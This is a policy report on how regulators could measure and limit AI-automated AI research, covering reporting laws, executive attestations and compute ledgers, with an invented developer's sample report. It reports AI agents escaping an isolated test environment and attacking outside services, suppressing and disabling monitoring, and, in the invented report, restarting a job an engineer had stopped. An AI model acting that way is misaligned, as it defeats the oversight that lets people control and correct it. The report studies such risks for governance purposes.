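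Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had only summaries of the follow-up conversations and saw no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. The case is a useful warning that ordinary choices about wording and follow-up can tilt a survey even without any intent to deceive.

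METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of automated research. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "<1%". It also objected that ruling out full automation is not enough, because progress could speed up enormously while people still set the direction. By November the question was less clear, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

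### What happens when a penalty depends on the number

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. Anthropic and OpenAI published their figures when no fines depended on them, and both had some reason to look advanced to customers and investors. A ban would reverse that incentive. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

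A company could improve its official numbers without lying, while AI did as much of the research as before. To reduce its share of AI-written merged code, it could keep experimental code out of the shared codebase or let its attribution records deteriorate. To reduce the share of tasks AI completes unaided, it could have someone press a button halfway through each one, because a task with even one human intervention would no longer count as unaided. Claude would no longer count as leading a project if a researcher split one high-level prompt into ten smaller ones. The company could also require human approval for every action on its permission list and let staff approve them in bulk.

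The same problem affects pretraining loss, a measure of capability based on how well a model has learned to predict text in its first stage of training. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns skills such as writing code. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss while putting more effort into that stage.

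Pairing measures helps when manipulating one disturbs the other, as with permission lists and time records. If a company requires approval for everything and its staff approve in bulk, the time records will show very little reviewing. An engineer who approves 4,000 lines of code in half an hour would have to read more than two lines a second. The company could make the records agree by having people spend longer on review, but that would provide some of the human control the rule was meant to secure.

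Someone can leave a page open without reading it, so an inspector could also take a random sample of approved work and look for errors that a careful reader would have caught. A stricter version adapts the sabotage tests proposed by Chan and colleagues. An AI tries to insert harmful changes in a controlled copy of the company's systems, and the inspector counts how many the reviewers stop. This test takes a lot of resources to set up, and reviewers who know about it will pay more attention than usual. But a company can do well on it only if it has people who understand the code.

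To assess how much work is automated, an inspector can compare the AI share a company claims with its output per person. Anthropic's engineers merged a steady amount of code per day for four years before agents arrived. If a company says that people write most of its code, but each of them merges several times what they did in 2024, it would need to explain the increase. The inspector can also check the share of compute used to run models internally, because agents can't work without it. A company could still evade the output comparison by merging less code, so an inspector would also want a count of experiments.

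Different rules need different combinations of measures. If a government wants to slow research that moves too fast, it should look mainly at acceleration, with speed-up and compute as evidence of the cause. Decisions, permissions and review time matter much more for a rule on human control, and the share of AI-written code is nearly irrelevant. A cap on the total share of research done by AI would be the hardest to enforce, since the company's choice of unit can change the measured share by a factor of three.

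A regulator could also base penalties on conduct, such as starting a large training run without the required approval, and use the measures only to decide where to inspect. Companies would then have less to gain from making their numbers look better, although they might still do so to avoid an inspection. Either way, the regulator would have to define the reference period, the size of a task and what counts as an intervention before the rule takes effect. It should also collect the baseline data before then, while companies have little reason to distort them.

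## Requiring developers to report their internal use of AI

Baseline data would have to come from the developers, who hold the records of internal use. A regulator can request those records case by case, or the law can require every developer to report the same facts on a schedule. California, New York and the European Union have all adopted reporting duties related to internal use. But these duties mostly require a company to report how dangerous it thinks its internal use is, which it can do accurately without revealing how much of its research is done by AI.

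### Duties in California, New York and the EU

California enacted its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the copy in the AGORA database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must report on internal use. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

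| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Routine report | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | A Model Report for each model placed on the market |
| Timing | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to | By market release, then usually every six months for the most capable models |
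| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What it reveals | Risk judgments | Risk judgments | Risk judgments and a general account of research use |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A company could let agents design and run nearly all its experiments, conclude that no such incident was foreseeable, and send California a truthful one-page summary that didn't mention the experiments.

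The word "any" also means that the company has to summarise only the assessments it makes. SB 53 largely lets the company decide, in its own published safety framework, how often to make them and how deep they go. That framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. SB 53 also requires a public report on each new model, but only when the company makes the model available to others.

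Incident reports could reveal more about internal use. Both states define a critical safety incident to include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The reporting form must also record whether an incident involved internal use. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, concluded that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose this.

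New York's version gives the regulator somewhat more control. Developers need the office's agreement to use a different reporting schedule, whereas in California they only have to inform the state. New York also forbids large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, owners and contacts, but it must also contain "all the information required by the office". The office might be able to use that clause to ask about research automation, although a company could argue that the legislature meant only corporate details. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

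The EU code comes closest to requiring companies to report research automation. Under Measure 7.1, a company must describe how it has used a model and expects to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Under Measure 7.3, it must also describe how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The AI Office receives these descriptions without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

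A company that answered these two measures honestly would reveal that AI takes part in its research, but not how much of the research AI does. The code requires descriptions, not numbers, so a company could probably comply by writing that its model helps with coding, data generation and testing. The duty to report also begins only when a company places a model on the market. A model kept internal never needs its own Model Report, though it might appear in another model's six-month plan.

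artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that companies may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The European Commission's power to demand information from companies was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

### Proposals in the United States

Three bills before Congress would create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None was law on 4 December 2026, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Congress has been slow to act on such bills. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

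The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to IFP, the July version would require developers to periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. These duties closely resemble New York's and would reveal just as little about research automation. The July version would also have overridden state laws, a provision that the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Representative Lori Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place.

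Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement alone would not cover a model the company uses only for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A regulator would probably learn more about research automation from this bill than from the other two measures, because on-site evaluators could watch the research instead of relying on the company's account.

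The AI Incident Reporting Act, a less prominent bill introduced in June, comes closer to the subject than any of these. It would require a report on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. But the requirement depends on what a model can do rather than what the company uses it for. A company could also argue that its agents do research only when told to, and so never unprompted.

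An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Because access depends on a planned release, the government would learn little about a model that a company never meant to release. Separately, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

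IFP recommends that companies voluntarily publish much more detail than any of these measures would provide, including how often people review each type of task, how much better internal models are than public ones, and how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. It would limit legal duties to risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave.

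That division may suit a country with no limit on research automation, where the government mainly wants to understand a trend. Under a ban or a cap, the facts on IFP's voluntary list would be the evidence of a violation, so a company breaking the rule would have a strong reason not to publish them.

### What to put in the report

Charnock and colleagues wrote the most detailed template, a table of questions about internally used models in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Under capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and how they score on a few research benchmarks. Under usage, it would list the tasks the models perform, say whether they typically run for seconds, hours or days without human direction, and give the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. The safety questions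 include whether the company has tested a model's ability to fool its monitoring. The governance questions include who has access and which uses the company itself prohibits, such as letting a model modify its own parameters.

Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four questions whose answers are valuable and place little burden on companies: what bad behaviour the company watches for, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards exist, and what share of pipeline changes people review. Only the last directly concerns how much of the work people still control. A regulator enforcing a limit on research automation would need to ask about usage first. It would also want a full list of internal models, since a company could most easily evade the other questions by leaving a model undeclared. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of active internal deployments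 but gave it a lower priority.

The table below is a short confidential report from an invented developer, Norvane. It adapts their questions to a rule on research automation and adds counts that an inspector could check.

| Item | Norvane's report for January to March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Models staff used | N-4, public since October; N-5, internal since 9 February, no release planned |
| Difference in ability | On Norvane's 200 research tasks, N-5 completes 116 and N-4 completes 82 |
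| Research use | N-4 writes code and generates training data. N-5 also designs and runs experiments, and debugs the training of N-6 |
| Experiments | 12,400, of which agents designed 7,440. Previous quarter: 9,000, of which agents designed 3,150 |
| Time without human input | Half of N-5's sessions lasted over 50 minutes; the longest lasted 31 hours |
| Changes to N-6's training pipeline | 1,900. A person read 1,140 in full and approved 570 from an AI-written summary. AI alone approved 190 |
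| Share of internal inference in March | N-5: 64 percent. N-4: 36 percent |
| New permissions | Since 1 March, N-5 may start experiments of up to 2,000 chip-hours without approval. The earlier limit was 500 |
| Incidents | On 3 March, N-5 restarted a job that an engineer had stopped |
| Missing records | Agent logs for 4 to 6 February |

A regulator can learn more from counts than from percentages here. The share of experiments that agents designed rose from 35 to 60 percent, while the number designed by people fell from 5,850 to 4,960. The higher share alone could reflect added experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, but the drop in the number designed by people means that agents may also have taken over some of their work.

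The entry on pipeline changes shows why the form has to define human review. Norvane could truthfully claim that people approved 90 percent of the changes, even though they read only 60 percent. Under a rule on human control, the regulator would want to look first at the 30 percent that people approved without reading. The form should also ask companies to report gaps in their records, because a company that has declared a three-day gap can't later give the same explanation for a three-week one.

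### Fixed dates or triggers

A requirement to report on fixed dates is easy to enforce because the regulator knows when a report is late, but the report can arrive long after the events it covers. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, so a report covering January to March would have arrived in April at the earliest. If the law had required notice within ten days of a new model's first internal use, the regulator would have known about the model by 6 March, 20 days before the leak.

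When changes in internal use trigger reports, the company has to notice each change, and it may disagree with the regulator about whether the change was significant. If changes are frequent, staff may rush the reports. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a report every 90 days or after a significant change in internal use, whichever comes sooner, but they leave the definition of "significant" to later work.

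Delaney and colleagues offer one possible definition in *Risk reporting for developers' internal AI model use*, guidance they published in April 2026 at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. As Charnock and colleagues summarise it, a developer would update its report whenever a change invalidated its published safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe to use. Each report's length would depend on how much capability or risk had grown since the last one. After a quarter with little change, the developer could mostly reaffirm its earlier argument, while a large jump in capability would require a full report.

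This would save work, but a trigger based on safety is better suited to a rule about danger than to one about research automation. Norvane might move from 35 to 60 percent without weakening its argument that N-5 is safe. Charnock and colleagues partly address this by asking for a report on any new use in research or other privileged work, even if the safety case already covers the risk. Norvane would then have to report when N-5 first designed an experiment, but perhaps not when it later designed most of them.

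A regulator could also require an extra report when a measure crosses a numerical trigger, such as a rise of ten percentage points since the last report in the share of experiments designed by agents. It would still need regular reports on fixed dates. If the share rose nine points between each quarterly report and the next, it would rise 36 points in a year without setting off the trigger, and only the regular reports would show the increase.

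### Public or confidential

California and New York keep the summaries on internal use confidential and exempt them from public records requests. From 2027, California will publish a yearly report that covers only incidents and leaves out the companies' names. New York's yearly report, which starts in 2028, may also include anything its office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which could include some general findings on internal use.

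There are good reasons to keep these reports confidential. How a company divides compute between models can reveal its research strategy or a new training run months before release. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a visible shift of compute towards internal research could push competitors to automate faster. Companies may also prefer not to look for weaknesses that they would have to publish.

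IFP generally prefers publication. It argues that most leading companies already know the general technical facts, and that the public interest in how far companies have automated their research outweighs commercial concerns. Publication also makes a false report riskier, because a researcher who knows that agents run most of the experiments can contradict a report that says otherwise only if they can read it.

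Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish a general report and give regulators or trusted outside evaluators a detailed one. Norvane's public version could state that an unreleased model designs 60 percent of its experiments and that people fully read 60 percent of the changes to its training pipeline. The chip-hour limit and the details of N-6 could stay in the confidential version. The regulator would have to choose which figures to publish, because Norvane might well choose the 90 percent figure.

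### Careful firms and secretive ones

A common objection is that reporting rules burden the companies that take them seriously without catching those that don't. SB 53's wording partly supports this. A company that assesses its internal use every month gives the regulator far more to criticise than one that writes a few paragraphs once a year, and a company that wants to hide a model can leave it out of its report.

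Fixed questions answer the first half of the objection fairly well, because a company can't shorten its report by investigating less if every developer must count its experiments and pipeline changes. The burden also falls on few companies. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 providers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of reporting, but they expect most of it to come from setting up the first inventory of internal models. After that, they say, each report can draw on tests and documents the company already produces.

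The alternative is voluntary disclosure, which requires even less of secretive companies. A coalition of campaign groups wrote in a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups asked for mandatory independent audits as well as transparency.

The second half of the objection is harder to answer. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can expose them later. That is plausible when an honest report can lead to nothing worse than criticism, but less plausible under a ban, even one with fines for lying. A written record deters a company only if the company expects someone to check it. If Norvane had left N-5 off its list, the form alone would not have revealed the omission, but an inspector with the chip records could have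 asked which model was using 64 percent of the company's internal inference.

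## Making executives answer for what the company reports

No inspector has time to check every entry in a report like Norvane's. An attestation gives a named executive a personal reason to get the entries right. The executive signs a statement that the report is true and complete, and risks a fine or prison for knowingly signing a false one.

A signature alone is weak protection, because a chief executive who signs whatever the legal department prepares can honestly say later that nobody mentioned N-5. A good rule therefore also requires the signatory to ask questions before signing and to record them. If N-5 then turns out to be missing from the list, either someone gave a false answer when the executive asked which models staff were using, or the executive never asked and lied about having asked.

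### The Sarbanes-Oxley model

The best-known law of this kind is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It makes the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company certify its financial reports in two ways.

Section 302 covers what officers have done to find out whether the company's reports are accurate. According to AuditXYZ's training course *SOX Section 302 and 906*, they certify in every quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed it, that it contains no material misstatement or omission, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for internal controls, the procedures that should bring errors to their attention, and certify that they have evaluated them. The part about controls is important because officers certify the contents only to the best of their knowledge,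 and an officer who didn't know about an error may have failed to set up a way of finding out. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the civil penalties, according to DFIN (2026), which sells compliance software.

Section 906 makes it a crime for an officer to certify a report knowing that it falls short of the requirements. The U.S. Code sets the maximum penalty at a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the officer does so "willfully". It is hard to see how someone could knowingly certify a false report without doing so willfully, and the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute* notes that the two maximums apply to the same act. However, courts often take "willfully" to mean that the person also knew the conduct was unlawful. A law on research automation could avoid this ambiguity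 by defining both "knowing" and "willfully".

It would also need a penalty for refusing to sign. The Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) pointed out that section 906, read literally, has no criminal penalty for an officer who submits no certification at all.

Research records are harder to certify than financial accounts because accountants have detailed standards for what counts as revenue, while nobody has agreed when an agent has "designed" an experiment. The records may also be less trustworthy. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the state's lawsuit as described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Before relying on agent logs, an executive would have to ask whether the agents could change them.

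### Whether certification changed companies

The evidence from accounting is mixed. In June 2002, shortly before the act passed, the SEC ordered the top officers of more than 900 large companies to certify their recent accounts under oath. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that share prices hardly reacted to whether a company certified on time, which suggests that investors learned little from the certifications.

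Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found, in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 companies did less to raise reported profits through accounting choices and more through business decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending to reach a target. The act also introduced new rules for auditors and internal controls, so the study can't isolate the effect of certification. Still, it gives a regulator reason to expect that executives who must answer for a number will sometimes change the work to reach it, and that their attestation will then be true.

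Prosecutors have also found it hard to prove what a chief executive knew. The first one they tried under section 906 was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and several testified that Scrushy knew about it. The jury still acquitted him on every count in 2005.

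### False statements under AI laws

California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's implementation of, or compliance with, its own safety framework, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If Norvane reported only half of its agent-designed experiments, it might not break this ban unless the false count also misled the state about one of those subjects.

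Before passing the ban, lawmakers exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the developer pays the penalty and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The section provides no penalty for individual executives.

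| Law | False statements covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | An officer's certificate for a financial report | $5 million and 20 years in prison, for the officer |
| US federal false-statements law | Material statements to the federal government | Five years in prison; usually $250,000 for a person or $500,000 for a company |
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risk and the company's own framework | $1 million per violation, for the company |
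| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for the company |
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for the company |

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the companies at the frontier. Fortune reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and New York's maximum of $3 million in less than half an hour. An EU fine of three percent of annual revenue would be about $2 billion at the same rate, so it is the only one of the three penalties that a frontier developer would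 notice in its accounts. The EU fine also covers negligence, so the Commission would not have to prove anyone meant to mislead it.

The federal false-statements law, section 1001 of the criminal code, can send individuals to prison, but prosecutors must prove that the person acted knowingly and willfully. The law covers voluntary statements and statements not made under oath. It applies only to matters within the federal government's jurisdiction, which would normally exclude a summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services. If Congress made developers report to the Commerce Department, as the FRONTIER Act would, section 1001 would apply to those reports without a new penalty clause. Concealment is generally a crime under section 1001 only if the person had a duty to disclose, so a regulator that wants to know about unreleased models has to ask about them explicitly.

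### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, which made its statements to investors much riskier than its statements to California. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company to people buying its shares, is dated 26 October. Under US securities law, buyers can sue over a material misstatement or misleading omission in a registration statement without proving that the company intended it. Directors and the officers who signed can defend themselves by showing that they made a reasonable investigation, so they have a reason to ask questions first. The offering raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. Damages can't exceed the offering price, and the actual amount would depend on how much the misstatement had affected the share price.

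From now on, Anthropic's chief executive and finance chief will also have to certify its quarterly and annual reports under Sarbanes-Oxley. Anthropic's risk reports are separate documents, so the certifications don't cover them. But investors can sue over misleading public statements made outside SEC filings if they show a loss and either intent or recklessness.

Securities law applies only to facts that matter to a reasonable investor, and facts about research automation now appear to qualify. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company warns it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

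Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic also told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under the company's policy, overall progress meets the threshold if it is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI plausibly caused the speedup, rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

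The difference between "may" and "has" can matter in court. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, for warning that security problems might arise when it allegedly already knew of one. Anthropic's position is easier to defend because the threshold depends on an uncertain estimate, whereas Alphabet's case involved a known software bug.

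Most warnings in Anthropic's S-1 filing are safer for the company because they are so general. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages and include the possibility that models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The filing also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Either warning would be very hard to prove false.

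Securities law also protects investors, not the public. Under a ban, a company would want to understate its automation to the regulator, and shareholders might have no complaint if the business did well. If the company were publicly listed, though, the regulator could compare what it told shareholders with what it told the regulator. If Norvane told shareholders that agents ran most of its research and told the regulator that people did, one of those statements would probably be false.

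### Allegations so far

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the framework called for protection against deception, sabotage of safety research and similar behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that risk level.

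OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had said in its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and it did not think this model did. No court appears to have decided the question. If one did, SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably favour a company whose own rule had two plausible readings, at least on the charge of misleading the public.

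California sued OpenAI in November over the July attack on Hugging Face, relying on laws older than SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes and does not mention SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models robustly and test them in secure environments. Unfair competition law covers misleading business statements generally, so the state does not have to connect each one to a catastrophe as large as SB 53 requires. The state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits.

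California says OpenAI disclosed more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of agents during testing, but refused to give detailed information on all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. If an OpenAI executive had attested that the answers were complete, the state could now check that statement against the company's incident records.

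### Two versions of one risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which assessed the models it had in mid-July, is a good test of what an attestation could catch. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both.

In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

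An ordinary attestation would probably not have caught this. The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, so an executive could have signed the attestation honestly and a prosecutor would have had no false statement to prosecute. The uncertainty was also real. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, later wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. METR's staff did not agree on one figure when they assessed the company's progress in October.

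The opposing argument is that Anthropic left out its own doubt. It had written privately that the figure might be above 2, but the public version gave readers a firmer answer. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts that undercut it. If an attestation had applied the same standard to risk reports, the signatory would have had to compare the two versions, and the private sentence would have been evidence of what the company knew.

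Anthropic could reply that it has to keep some research details from competitors. That might justify withholding the 1.97 and the indicator behind it, but it is a weaker reason for omitting the uncertainty, which the company could have conveyed in half a sentence without revealing any research method.

The omission matters more if a legal limit applies. If the limit had been 2, "not yet by a factor of 2" would have been a claim of compliance, and the regulator would have needed to know that the company itself doubted it. An attestation would have helped only if it covered the report's completeness, not just its truth, and explicitly included internal estimates that disagreed with the published one.

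Even then, somebody had to read both versions. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the public one, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which ordinary readers had little way to check. METR could describe the difference because its agreement with Anthropic, which let Anthropic redact non-public information, also let METR disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on what was missing. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of another part of the same report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but did not use it. In a separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

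Personal liability could also make internal reports less frank. If the sentence about exceeding 2 could help convict an executive, a careful lawyer would advise staff not to write it. A regulator could reduce this risk by exempting companies that disclose their internal disagreements, so that an executive would be liable only for hiding an estimate.

### A statement precise enough to be false

Whether anyone can break an attestation depends on its wording. The table shows two versions that Norvane's chief executive might sign for the first quarter of 2027.

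| Subject | Too vague to be false | Precise enough to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "We maintain appropriate awareness of the models our teams use." | "From 1 January to 31 March, N-4 and N-5 were the only language models that wrote code, designed experiments or generated training data for us." |
| Experiments | "AI supports our researchers, who remain central to our work." | "Agents designed 7,440 of our 12,400 experiments. I count an experiment as an agent's if no person wrote or changed its plan before it ran." |
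| Human review | "We apply robust oversight to important changes." | "A person read every changed line in 1,140 of the 1,900 changes to N-6's training pipeline." |
| Acceleration | "We do not believe AI has dramatically accelerated our progress." | "Our central estimate is 1.8 times our 2024 rate, and our range is 1.3 to 2.6. Annex B contains every internal estimate above 2." |
| Inquiries | "I have made the inquiries I considered appropriate." | "On 9 April I asked the heads of training, inference and security to list every model their teams had run. Annex C contains their signed answers." |
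| Missing records | "Our records are complete in all material respects." | "Agent logs for 4 to 6 February are missing. I know of no other gap longer than an hour." |

The vague version resembles the assurances in the California case, where the state now has to persuade a court that OpenAI's monitoring was not robust. With the precise version, an inspector can look for omissions, which are much easier to establish than the acceleration itself. For example, if an internal memo contained an estimate of 2.3 that was missing from Annex B, the entry on acceleration would be false, whatever the true acceleration was.

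Companies would object that nobody can vouch for 12,400 experiments and that honest executives would face prosecution over counting errors, and they would be right if the law punished every error. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids this problem by reserving criminal penalties for officers who know that a report is deficient. A law on research automation could do the same and give companies a few weeks to correct mistakes they find themselves. Prosecutors could then charge a manager who had lied in Annex C, but not an executive who had asked the right people and received wrong answers.

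If the company chooses who signs, it might pick a compliance officer who knows little about the research and has no power to change it. It would be safer to require signatures from both the chief executive, who can order staff to answer, and the head of research, who would notice an implausible answer. Neither could credibly claim ignorance of a model that used 64 percent of Norvane's internal inference. One job record in which a third model had written code would be enough for an inspector to show that the entry on models was false.

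## Accounting for computing power used inside the company

A developer can leave a model out of a report, but the model still needs chips, which are harder to hide. An inspector can look for undeclared chip use with a compute ledger, which works much like a set of financial accounts. The inspector adds up all the chip-hours the developer had available over a period, then subtracts the hours it spent serving customers, training declared models and running declared experiments. The developer has to explain the remaining hours.

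Developers already keep most of the records. Chan and colleagues expect them to track compute meticulously, because it is expensive and staff have to reserve hardware for a large training run months ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, concluded that developers are best placed to track how far AI has automated their research, and that inferring it from indirect outside signals would be "far less reliable". A regulator therefore needs the company's own figures, plus enough outside records to catch false ones.

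### Building the ledger

Suppose Norvane, the invented developer, has a million identical chips. Over the 90 days from January to March 2027, they provide 2,160 million chip-hours.

| Line | Million chip-hours | Norvane's own record | Possible outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total available | 2,160 | Equipment lists and cloud contracts | Chip makers' sales, cloud providers' bills, electricity use |
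| Repairs and idle time | 151 | Monitoring of each chip | Spot checks on site |
| Serving customers | 756 | Server logs | Customers' bills |
| Declared training | 432 | Job scheduler | Power and network patterns |
| Declared experiments | 648 | Job scheduler | A sample of experiments |
| Declared internal inference | 130 | Server logs | Re-running a sample |
| Remainder | 43 | None | None |

The total matters most, because a chip left out of it is also left out of the remainder. Chip makers know how many chips they sold to a developer, and cloud providers know how many they rented to it. Google designs its own AI chips, so an inspector there would also have to ask the factories that make them. IFP wants the US export control agency to keep track of sales of American chips, and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute that don't depend on another country's cooperation.

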